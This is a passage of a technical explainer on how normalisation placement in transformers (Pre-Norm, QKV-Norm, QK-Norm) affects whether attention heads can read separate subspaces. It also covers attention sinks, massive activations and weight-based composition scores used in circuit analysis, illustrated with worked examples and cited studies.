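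The five-token example meets this condition. If head 1's attention is perfectly sharp, every token has a position code, a type code and a previous-type label, each of length 1, when head 2 reads it. Every vector has length √3, so Pre-Norm divides all the scores by the same number. If head 1 had written no label at START, START's vector would have length √2, and later heads would read its position and type about 22% too strongly.

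Keeping the vector in each subspace at a constant length removes one free number per subspace. In three dimensions, the vector lies on a sphere, so two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, specify it. In one dimension, just two points have the required length, so the subspace can store only a yes or a no. A five-dimensional stream could hold one sphere and one circle, which have three free numbers between them, but not two spheres, which would need six dimensions.

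The theorem's proof has two gaps. One concerns constants. Let p and p′ be any two values of the position part, and let t and t′ be any two values of the type part. If |x|² is the same for all four combinations, then

```
|p + t|² − |p′ + t|² − |p + t′|² + |p′ + t′|²  =  2 (p − p′) · (t − t′)  =  0
```

So the changes in one part must be perpendicular to the changes in the other, but the parts themselves need not be. Suppose the position part is (±1, 0, 1) and the type part is (0, ±1, 1), with the two signs chosen independently. Their dot product is always 1, yet their sum always has length √6. According to the published proof, a constant nonzero dot product would make one part depend on the other, but these parts are independent. We can fix this by treating the constant (0, 0, 2) as a separate part, which makes all three parts perpendicular and constant in length. In general, the theorem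 holds once we reassign the constants in this way.

The other gap is harder to repair. Consider the stream

```
x = (a, b, √(2 − a² − b²))
```

where a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1. Its length is always √2, so one head can read a and another can read b without interference, even though neither value lies on a sphere. The third coordinate makes up for every change in length. The proof allows for terms that depend on several values at once, but it assumes that each term must have a constant length by itself. That isn't true here, because the changes cancel.

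The theorem must therefore also assume that each part depends only on its own content. Without this assumption, a single extra coordinate can keep the length constant for any number of values, whereas the spheres need one per subspace. An MLP could approximate that single coordinate, since it can compute a nonlinear function of several values.

Pre-Norm also doesn't limit what a transformer can compute in principle. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that a decoder layer with normalisation can simulate one without it, using mirrored vectors with controlled lengths. The theorem of Menary and colleagues is best understood as a limit on one way of storing information, in separate parts that linear maps can read directly.

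Even for that way of storing information, training pushes the model to manage interference only for combinations that appear in the data. Menary and colleagues therefore expect a fully trained model to manage interference on familiar inputs, but they expect problems during training or on unfamiliar combinations.

### Changing where the model normalises

Menary and colleagues' proposed solution, QKV-Norm, is to read first and normalise afterwards. The two designs compute these scores, leaving out fixed constants:

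```
Pre-Norm:   (W_Q x / |x|) · (W_K y / |y|)
QKV-Norm:   (W_Q x / |W_Q x|) · (W_K y / |W_K y|)
```

If W_K reads only position, then neither W_K y nor its length depends on type. By the third theorem, QKV-Norm therefore requires only linearly independent subspaces, as a model without normalisation does.

Tokens A and B show the difference. If the key reads both position coordinates, their keys after normalisation are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A query along the first coordinate gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8, whatever their types.

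But if the key reads only the first coordinate, as before, QKV-Norm turns both 2 and 1.6 into 1, so the tokens get the same score. QKV-Norm doesn't restrict the lengths of the stored parts, but it discards the length of what a head reads, so each subspace still loses one free number when a head reads it.

QKV-Norm also works in full language models. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined it with normalisation after the addition in the MLPs, to stabilise training rather than to make subspaces separable. With Pre-Norm, the bound on the size of updates to the query weights grows with the sizes of the key, value and output matrices, whereas with QKV-Norm it depends only on the output matrix.

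To compare designs, they trained models with 550 million parameters on 400 billion tokens. Replacing Pre-Norm with QKV-Norm in attention alone reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.30 to 19.96 on one standard body of text. The full HybridNorm design had a perplexity of 20.00, but its accuracy on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings rose from 52.0% to 53.4%. The gains are small, and better separability may not be the cause, since the researchers didn't measure it. In Menary and colleagues' own arithmetic models, QKV-Norm generalised worse than Pre-Norm.

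A more common variant, QK-Norm, normalises queries and keys but not values. Some models add it on top of Pre-Norm. Normalising a vector gives the same result whether or not we first divide it by |x|, so QK-Norm cancels the shared factor in the attention scores, provided it normalises each head's queries and keys separately. With Pre-Norm, the factor still scales the values, which affects how much a head writes. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, the OLMo 2 models use QK-Norm without Pre-Norm. The shared factor therefore doesn't scale their values either.

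Theorists who construct transformers by hand have run into the same problem. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a way to store a whole number z as a multiple of (z, 1, −z, −1). Normalisation turns any such multiple into the same code for z. This works only if the code is the whole input. If the stream also holds other values, Pre-Norm rescales the code by a factor that can differ between positions.

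To fix this, *The Transformer Cookbook* adds a linear map before the normalisation, so that a layer can select the components it needs before dividing. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) makes a similar change, called projected pre-norm. The learned constants in ordinary RMSNorm can't make this selection because they are applied after the division.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lets each layer mask out unwanted dimensions before it normalises. The model can store a number z as (z, 1, −z, −1)/√(z² + 1), so 3 becomes (3, 1, −3, −1)/√10. These vectors have the same length for every z, so they all lie on a sphere. This hand-designed encoding uses four coordinates to store one number.

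### The shape of what a head writes

Compositional annotation requires an earlier head to write its output in a form that a later head can read separately. A head's message from a position is the vector it would copy from that position.

Without normalisation, the message W_OV y can have any length. Pre-Norm divides y by its length, so the message becomes W_OV y/|y|. The vectors y/|y| lie on a sphere, which W_OV maps to an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. Menary and colleagues call this message structure a spheroid. They suggest that it may help circuits to form because it is already close to the sphere that a later head needs.

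This is only partly right. W_OV has low rank, so it flattens most of the stream's dimensions and turns the sphere into a filled ellipsoid, just as a globe's shadow is a disc rather than a ring. A Pre-Norm message can therefore lie anywhere inside the ellipsoid, so it has a maximum length but can be arbitrarily short. QKV-Norm normalises the 64 values after the flattening, so every message lies on the ellipsoid's surface if W_O has full rank.

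| Design | Structure needed for separability | Free numbers, with N dimensions and S subspaces | Shape of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | Linearly independent subspaces | N | Unrestricted length |
| Pre-Norm | Perpendicular spheres | N − S (N − S − 1 with LayerNorm) | Ellipsoid, usually filled |
| QKV-Norm | Linearly independent subspaces | N − S | Surface of an ellipsoid |

Pre-Norm messages may still have nearly constant lengths. If the information that a head reads lies on a sphere and |x| is constant, the head always reads a vector of the same length. If W_OV also stretches all the relevant directions equally, the message lies on a sphere too, so a suitable format in one layer can carry over to the next. In the five-token example, head 1 copies type codes that all have the same length, so its labels do too.

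High dimension also helps. If stream vectors were spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions, the length of a 64-dimensional reading would typically vary by only about 8%. Real stream vectors are not spread evenly, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Diffuse attention shortens the vector a head writes. If a head divides its attention equally between two perpendicular messages of length 1, it writes a vector of length 0.71. It writes a vector of length 1 only if it attends entirely to one of them.

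For a later layer to read the new label without interference, changes in the label must be perpendicular to changes in everything else in the stream if the model uses Pre-Norm, while with QKV-Norm the label only has to occupy a linearly independent subspace.

### Approximate separability

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, their directions can't all be linearly independent. As with a, b and c in the plane, at least one is a combination of the others, so the features can't all be separated exactly. The model can still keep the overlaps small, and attention can tolerate some error because the right token only has to score clearly higher than the rest.

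*The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction for looking up positions that uses vectors of length about 1 whose dot products with each other are at most ε. The number of such vectors that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. If ε is 1/4, the correct position scores at least 3/4 and every other position at most 1/4. Scaling up the query can then widen this gap until softmax puts almost all the attention on the correct position.

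In that construction, the part that a head reads contains only one code at a time. If one vector holds many features, their overlaps add up. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036, positive or negative. A head that reads one feature alongside 20 others of equal strength would therefore typically be off by about 0.16 times that strength. With 200 others, the error would be about 0.5 times that strength. Superposition therefore works best when few of the stored features are present at once.

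Pre-Norm's condition on length can also hold approximately. Suppose the stream has 100 perpendicular parts whose squared lengths average 1 and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total squared length is then about 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so the length varies by only about 2.5%. Each part's length varies too much for the part to stay near a sphere, but the variations mostly average out in the total. They wouldn't if one strongly varying part made up most of it.

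A large constant part also makes the tokens' lengths more similar. If we add the same perpendicular vector of length 5 to tokens A and B, their total lengths become 5.74 and 5.41, and their normalised scores become 0.35 and 0.30, so A again scores higher than B. But both scores are smaller, so the head needs larger weights to attend just as sharply.

Trained models seem to have both advantages to some extent. Guda (2026, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*) found that in seven models, the standard deviation of the stream's length across prompts was only 2% to 4% of the average. Guda also notes that a few coordinates with very large values contribute much of the length but stay roughly constant across inputs. However, attention compares positions within one prompt, and lengths may vary more within a prompt than across prompts.

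In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's division in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number. After some further training, the models predicted text almost as well as before. That training penalized uneven vector lengths, so these models can work with nearly constant lengths, but their lengths may not have been nearly constant before the training. The vectors at the first token and at end-of-text markers were consistently longer than the rest, so the researchers left them out when they calculated the target length.

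A head can tolerate more variation when the keys it must distinguish point in more different directions. Suppose the correct token's stream vector is 3% longer than a competitor's. If the two keys are otherwise equally long and the correct one points in the same direction as the query, the competitor gets a higher attention score only if the angle between the keys is less than about 14°. A head that matches words stored in nearly perpendicular directions can therefore tolerate a lot of variation, but a previous-token head can tolerate less if neighbouring positions have similar codes.

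## Do trained models keep written subspaces readable?

Attention tolerates some interference, so whether a trained model's subspaces stay readable depends on the size of the errors in the attention scores and on the gap between the top two tokens' scores.

### When small errors matter

Suppose a head gives position t the attention a_t, and some disturbance shifts the score there by a small amount δ_t. Softmax then changes the attention by approximately

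```
a_t × (δ_t − average of all the δ's, weighted by attention)
```

If one token has all the attention, the weighted average is that token's δ, so its attention doesn't change. The other tokens' attention doesn't change either, because a_t = 0 for each of them. If two tokens each have half the attention, their shares each change by a quarter of the difference between their δ's.

Menary and colleagues built a theory of circuit stability on this contrast. Small errors in queries and keys barely change sharply focused attention, but diffuse attention passes them on. In the five-token example, making the matching key 10% longer raises its attention only from 97.4% to 98.4%. But with only two keys that both score 5, making one 10% longer raises its attention from 50% to 62%.

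Some diffuse heads are less sensitive to errors in key length than others. A head whose query is close to zero spreads its attention evenly whatever the keys are, so these errors don't affect it. A head that spreads its attention because its keys are alike is affected, although the errors tend to cancel over many tokens if they are unrelated to the messages.

When a head's attention is sharply focused on one token, small errors are less likely to change which token it attends to, but they still affect what it writes. If that token's value vector is 5% too long, the head's output is also 5% too long.

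Focused attention also has its own way of failing. Let w* be the score of the token that the head should attend to, and w_t the score of a rival. Circuit collapse occurs when the errors favour the rival by more than the gap w* − w_t. Under Pre-Norm the errors rescale whole keys, so let κ* and κ_t be the fractional changes in the lengths of the two keys. For positive scores, the head switches to the rival when

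```
w* / w_t  <  (1 + κ_t) / (1 + κ*)
```

The rival overtakes the correct token if the errors favour the rival's key by a larger ratio than the ratio by which the correct token leads. This is why tokens A and B changed places.

The switch is abrupt. In this example, the correct key scores 200 and the rival 190, and the error shortens the first key and lengthens the second by the same percentage:

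| Error | Correct score | Rival's score | Attention on the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 190 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 198 | 191.9 | 99.8% |
| 2% | 196 | 193.8 | 90% |
| 3% | 194 | 195.7 | 15% |
| 4% | 192 | 197.6 | 0.4% |

If the keys start out equally long and the correct one points along the query, a 10% difference between the errors is enough to confuse keys up to about 25° apart.

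### Artificial noise in an addition model

To test the theory, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to do sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846), with one token per character. The main model had ten layers, each with twelve attention heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

They first measured the lengths of the stream vectors each head attended to, relative to the head's median. They weighted each vector by its attention and excluded the token that begins every sequence. With Pre-Norm, 90% of the distribution lay within 20% of the median. With QKV-Norm, which doesn't constrain these lengths, the spread was much wider, though the two designs differed less in one of two model variants.

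A range of ±20% is not especially tight. Vectors at its two ends differ in length by a factor of 1.5, which could reverse the ranking of keys up to 48° apart. But training has fitted the weights to the usual lengths, so the spread alone doesn't show that heads attend to the wrong tokens.

To see how much an unexpected change would matter, the researchers added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and messages in the trained Pre-Norm model. With 1% noise in all layers at once, accuracy fell by about 10%. Noise of a few percent did little harm when they added it only to the queries and keys of focused heads, which put at least 95% of their attention on one token. The same noise did most of the damage in heads that gave no token more than 70% of their attention, so circuit collapse can't explain most of the fall in accuracy.

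That pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because diffuse heads are more common in this model or more important to its answers. Noise also builds up with depth, since later layers receive inputs that earlier noise has shifted.

The collapse test therefore disturbed each layer separately. At 11% noise, 1% of the focused attention patterns switched to a different token. Two model variants reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5% noise. Even a 1% rate matters because the main model has 120 heads. If all of them were focused, about one would switch at every position.

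Menary and colleagues simulated the interference rather than observing it, which they acknowledge is the main limit of these experiments. Their noise was independent for each head, but Pre-Norm divides a position's whole vector by one number, so real interference would affect every head in a layer at once. The experiments measure how fragile the model would be under interference, but not how often subspaces actually interfere with each other.

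The comparison with QKV-Norm is a more direct test, because that design removes the interference. The models trained on sums of three, four or six numbers, and the researchers then tested them on other lengths as well:

| Numbers in the sum | Pre-Norm accuracy | QKV-Norm accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6 (as in training) | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

QKV-Norm did worse on unfamiliar inputs, and by a wide margin on the longest sums, which suggests that interference is not the main obstacle there. QKV-Norm also discards the length of the vectors a head reads, which may explain the worse results if that length is useful.

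Language models use the length of their keys. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) took a standard model with 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys between texts without changing their directions, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.188. In a model that normalises its queries and keys, the same swap raised the loss by only 0.00012.

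This doesn't show that the models benefit from interference, because the exchange scrambles both the numerator and the denominator of a key's length, which is |W_K x|/|x| in a Pre-Norm model. The numerator measures how much of the token's vector lies in the subspace that the head reads, which is legitimate information. Only the denominator depends on the vector's components outside that subspace.

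### Taking the normalisation out

GPT-2 barely needs LayerNorm's varying denominator. Baroni and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number, but they had to do so gradually because replacing every denominator at once ruined the model. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, layer by layer, then did the queries and keys, the values, and finally the output. They trained the model further after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in total.

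The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. On text like that used for the extra training, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On a second collection of text, it was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best comparison model. Longer training did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

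The one failure came on the unfiltered version of the second collection, which contained control characters and other tokens absent from the training text. GPT-2 XL's average loss jumped from 2.4 to 130, but its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, because a few sequences produced extremely overconfident predictions. Dividing by the actual length may therefore matter most as a safeguard against vectors that were rare in training.

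Removing LayerNorm helps circuit analysis by making virtual weights exact. Normally they leave out the scaling factor from Pre-Norm, which researchers usually treat as constant. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error at the model's output. In the original GPT-2 Small, they estimated each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the scaling factor held fixed, then compared this with the effect of actually subtracting the head's vector. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect, whereas the error was zero without LayerNorm.

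So in an ordinary model, one head's output noticeably changes the scale at which the output matrix reads everything else. But some of the 49% may not affect predictions, because rescaling moves the scores of all possible next tokens together, and a shift shared by all the scores doesn't change the softmax output.

Attribution patching was no more accurate in the models without LayerNorm. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations from one input with those from another. Its errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the MLPs, which a circuit analyst still has to deal with after removing LayerNorm.

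The experiment also showed that some components work by interfering with other subspaces through the shared divisor. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that favour no particular token. These vectors make the stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks all the other contributions and the prediction becomes less certain. After the researchers removed LayerNorm, the model became overconfident, and ablating the three main confidence neurons no longer changed the loss.

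### Tokens that become nearly unreadable

The first token is an extreme case of the same effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of its stream vector grows from about 500 to about 3,600 in an early layer, which is close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in the Llama and Qwen models. A few tokens, mainly the first one and delimiters such as full stops and newlines, acquire enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates.

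In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, the fourth block creates the huge activations. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of its input. If both readings use nearly the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input along that direction, so a vector aligned with it produces a huge output. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text and aligns it with that direction. The huge values then remain in the residual stream until the 62nd block adds their negative.

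Write such a vector as s + r, where s is the massive part and r is everything else. Pre-Norm turns it into

```
(s + r) / |s + r|   ≈   s/|s| + r/|s|
```

The first term is almost the same for every affected token, because the ratios between the large coordinates are nearly fixed. The second term holds the token's own information and is very small. If tokens A and B both had a perpendicular massive part of length 1,000, their scores of 2 and 1.6 would shrink to 0.0020 and 0.0016. A head would need weights hundreds of times larger to distinguish them, and it would apply those same weights to ordinary tokens.

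These vectors nearly meet the constant-length part of the orthogonal-spheres condition, since one massive, fixed component accounts for almost all of their length. But later layers can hardly read anything else from them. The other information remains in the stream and becomes readable again once a late block cancels the massive component.

A token with a nearly constant vector has a nearly constant key. Heads whose queries lie close to that key put much of their attention on the token by default, which makes it an attention sink. Induction heads use START this way when they find no match.

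Massive activations are not necessary for sinks, though. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens using different kinds of normalisation. They compared prediction error, the largest activation and the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads rely on the first token:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
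| Pre-Norm, with each block's output also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output normalised, and only queries and keys normalised on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sinks remained in every design, while the massive activations mostly disappeared. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm show the same pattern. The first token's vector kept an ordinary length, but the share of heads that gave that token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

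Models seem to form attention sinks because a head has no other way to turn off its output. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that could scale down its output based on the current vector, the sink ratio fell to 6.4% and the largest activation fell to 186, without worsening perplexity.

### Layers that undo the previous layer's write

For ordinary tokens, a different risk is that a later layer may cancel a label before anything reads it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 means identical). Random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.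 Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

If both vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. To check that the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers scaled the first layer's output to the stream. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more strongly. In some early layers, removing the first layer's output made the second layer write in the same direction as the missing vector, which partly restored it.

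The cancellation affects only some subspaces. To identify them, the researchers approximated each layer by a matrix that gives its response to small changes in its input. Of the fifty directions of this matrix that carried the most of the preceding layer's output, many had eigenvalues near −1, so the layer cancelled whatever arrived along them. Another group had eigenvalues near 0.5, so the layer strengthened what arrived along those by half. In pairs of layers without the cancellation, most eigenvalues were near 0.

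A label can therefore last for many layers if it lies outside the cancelled directions. Cancelled information may also have been moved to another subspace, since a layer that moves information also writes the negative of the old copy. This measurement can't distinguish moving from deleting. The researchers suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

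*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* gives two reasons why normalisation can't be the main cause of this effect. If layernorm blindness led a layer to write too much and the next layer trimmed the excess, the whole contribution would shrink, but the layers cancel some directions and strengthen others. The effect is also strong in Gemma 2, which normalises each block's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which doesn't normalise the input at all. Normalisation could still contribute, since both models normalise somewhere. Models learn the effect during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then kept growing.

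GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show the effect, so how long labels last in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how long they last in other models. This matters because so much work on circuits uses GPT-2.

### Queries and keys in current models

Many recent open models normalise queries and keys to keep training stable, since long queries and keys produce very large scores that make training erratic. Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, quotes Qwen 3's developers giving stability as their reason.

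Whether QK-Norm also makes subspaces separable depends on what the model divides by. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Headwise QK-Norm divides each head's key by its own length. Layerwise QK-Norm concatenates the keys of all heads in a layer and divides the resulting vector by its length. Each version normalizes queries the same way as keys.

Suppose one head's key reads the position parts of tokens A and B, and another's reads their type parts. With headwise normalisation, the position head gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8, as under QKV-Norm. With layerwise normalisation, A's combined key has length √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 and B's has length √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06. The position head's scores are then 0.71 for A and 0.78 for B, so their order is reversed, as it was under Pre-Norm. Type interferes with position again, this time because another head in the layer reads type.

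| Design | What can rescale a head's keys | What can rescale its values |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm alone | Anything in the stream | Anything in the stream |
| Pre-Norm with layerwise QK-Norm | Anything that some head's key in the layer reads | Anything in the stream |
| Pre-Norm with headwise QK-Norm | Only what the head's own key reads | Anything in the stream |

So the headwise version fully meets the separability condition for attention scores if the subspaces are linearly independent. The layerwise version only partly meets it. With dozens of heads in a layer, the variations in their readings may partly average out, which would leave little interference. Both versions are in use. *SwiftQK* describes the layerwise version as the choice of recent open model series, while *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes separate factors for each head as common.

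Qwen 3 keeps Pre-Norm, so the shared factor still scales its values. According to Sun and colleagues, it also has massive activations. OLMo 2 doesn't apply the shared factor to the input of each attention block, but it normalises the block's output, which is the sum of what all the heads write. If one head writes a long vector, the labels that other heads write at the same position become shorter. A later head with headwise QK-Norm could still match such a label correctly, because it would discard the label's length.

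Models with multi-head latent attention can't easily normalise their keys, because they save memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys. Kimi's developers instead used QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores get too large. Those weights are the same for every token, so QK-Clip leaves Pre-Norm's interference in place. Han and colleagues showed that models with latent attention can use headwise QK-Norm if they store one extra number per token for each group of heads that shares keys. In models with 400 million parameters, average accuracy was 46.33% with this method and 44.75% with QK-Clip.

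Better separability has not produced an obvious gain in large models. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, QK-Norm lowered the validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 at 190 million parameters but made no difference at 1 billion. At 7 billion, the loss was 2.90 with QK-Norm and 2.89 without. Their design, which builds queries and keys from sines and cosines of the input so that the input vector's length affects their direction, reached 2.86. That might mean length is worth keeping, but the design also adds a nonlinear step before the queries and keys, which could help for other reasons.

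Discarding length has two drawbacks for a head that must find a label. First, if a token has almost nothing in the subspace that the head reads, headwise normalisation scales up what little is there to the length of a real label, even though it may be only overlap from other features. Second, normalisation limits the scores. With 128 dimensions per head and no learned rescaling, a perfect match scores at most √128, or about 11.3, so against 100,000 tokens that score 0, it would receive only about 45% of the attention.

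Learned constants can raise this limit, but models with QK-Norm seem weaker on long texts. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that QK-Norm can limit performance on them. Tao and colleagues hid one relevant passage among distracting text and measured, as a ratio, how strongly attention favoured it. The ratio was 0.238 for the 7-billion-parameter model with QK-Norm and 0.272 for the standard one.

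## Can these connections be read from the weights?

Virtual weights, the products that connect an earlier head to a later one, are the same for every text, so we can look for connections without running the model. But in a trained model almost all of these products are non-zero, so it is hard to tell a real connection from accidental overlap. Measures of connection strength differ mainly in how much they count directions that a head barely uses.

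### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their composition score for a reading matrix R and a writing matrix W is

```
C = |R W| / (|R| |W|)
```

W is the earlier head's OV matrix. R is the later head's QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and the later head's OV matrix for V-composition. The score is 0 when the product RW is zero, and it can't exceed 1.

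Wang uses the whole QK matrix for K-composition, even though only W_K reads the keys, because a key direction that no query ever matches has no effect on attention. Using W_K alone would count that direction fully, even though the QK matrix gives it no weight. Wang also proves that the case where one head's output enters both the queries and the keys doesn't need a separate score, because that score could never exceed the score for Q- or K-composition alone.

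In the five-token example, the previous-token head copies four numbers from the type block to the previous-type block, so its OV matrix has size 2. The induction head's QK matrix and the product of the two matrices both have size 10, so the K-composition score is 10/(10 × 2) = 0.5.

The bug that Elhage and colleagues later corrected came from a shortcut for computing this score. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front preserves the product's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) but can change its Frobenius norm. For example, suppose A moves the second coordinate into the first and discards everything else, while B keeps only the first coordinate. Both BA and AB have a trace of 0, but BA, which applies A first, is non-zero, while AB is zero.

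The code reordered the matrices anyway, computing the size of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or a similar reordering instead of the size of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head. The reordered product is large only if the earlier head reads what the later head's queries read and writes what that head's keys read. The induction circuit does both, so the original diagram was nearly an induction detector. It filtered out other composition, including the second source that feeds two of the induction heads.

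### What counts as a high score

A connection that works perfectly can score only 0.5, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) helps explain why. The SVD expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Each part reads along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called a singular value, and writes along another direction. The reading directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions.

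Let p_k be the k-th reading direction's share of the reader's total squared singular values, and let q_l be the same share for the writer's l-th writing direction. If θ_kl is the angle between the two directions, then, as Wang shows,

```
C² = sum over k and l of   p_k q_l cos²θ_kl
```

The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. In the five-token example, each head uses four directions equally, which gives 16 pairs. Four of the pairs line up and the rest are perpendicular, so C² is 4/16 and C is 0.5. A score of 1 is possible only if each matrix has a single direction and both share it. If two heads in GPT-2 small used the same 64 directions equally, they would score only 0.125.

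The formula also gives the score expected by chance. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between any vector and d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any other. A weighted average of these squared cosines also has an expected value of 1/d, whatever the singular values. For GPT-2 small, the expected C² is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from their scores.

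The spread of scores around chance does depend on the singular values. Wang calculates the standard deviation of C² for each pair of heads and uses it to measure the pair's distance from 1/d. In one example from GPT-2 small, the pair lies 15.7 standard deviations above chance, while complete separation (a score of zero) would lie 36 below it. These figures imply that the pair's C² is only about 44% above chance and its score is 0.043 instead of 0.036, so a statistically clear connection can still be a small part of what either head does.

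### Splitting heads into single directions

The composition score worked in a two-layer model, but *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found it too noisy in GPT-2 small. The paper tested the score on a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by experimenting on the running model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, the task of producing whichever of two names a sentence doesn't repeat. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition, inhibition heads use that information to steer mover heads away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other name. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs.

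This can happen because C averages over all pairs of directions. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally and share exactly one, while their other directions overlap only at chance level. The shared direction accounts for one of 4,096 pairs, so it raises C only from 0.036 to about 0.039. Keeping only the rank-one part of the writer that uses the shared direction raises C to 0.125.

Merullo and colleagues made this split with the SVD. In their circuit, head L8H6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from 0) is an inhibition head and L9H9 is a mover head. One of L8H6's 64 rank-one parts had a Q-composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average of the 64. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. The duplicate-token head L3H0 had two, which connect to the values of the inhibition heads. In a second model, Pythia-160M, an inhibition head also composed with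 a mover head mainly through one part.

The split did not help with induction. When Merullo and colleagues scored the parts of the previous-token head L4H11 against the keys of the induction head L5H5, no part stood out. This may be because one direction is enough for an inhibition head to indicate which of two names to avoid, while a previous-token label must distinguish thousands of tokens, so we would expect it to spread over many directions. Scoring the whole matrix should work better for a broad connection like this one.

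Another weakness is that the SVD doesn't always give a unique answer. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions is equally valid, so a single SVD direction need not correspond to a single piece of information. Some evidence suggests that it often does. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of what individual signals respond to. Most of these signals used one SVD direction. They then tested whether each description distinguished text that activated the signal from random text. It did so for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A loose description can pass this test, since it only has to distinguish activating text from random text.

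The method has also been useful beyond small models. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies the same split to heads in Llama-70B that pick out list items that meet a condition. These heads rely on only a few directions of their QK matrices.

Merullo and colleagues recovered most of the name circuit from the weights alone, starting from the inhibition head L7H9. The search relied on already knowing that L7H9 mattered. They also found new connections into the mover head L9H9, the strongest from L8H3. They could not tell from the weights what L8H3 does, so they had to run the model, and they found that this head often attends to words that could plausibly continue the text.

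### The projection kernel

We can also ignore how strongly a head uses each direction and compare only the subspaces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do this with principal angles. To find the first principal angle between two subspaces, take one direction from each so that the angle between them is as small as possible. Then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until none are left. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

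```
PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + ... + cos²θ_m
```

The floor and a wall of a room are two planes that share one line. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, so their projection kernel is 1, the number of dimensions they share. If the wall leaned to 60° from the floor, the kernel would be 1.25. For two 64-dimensional subspaces, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64. For random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small's residual stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

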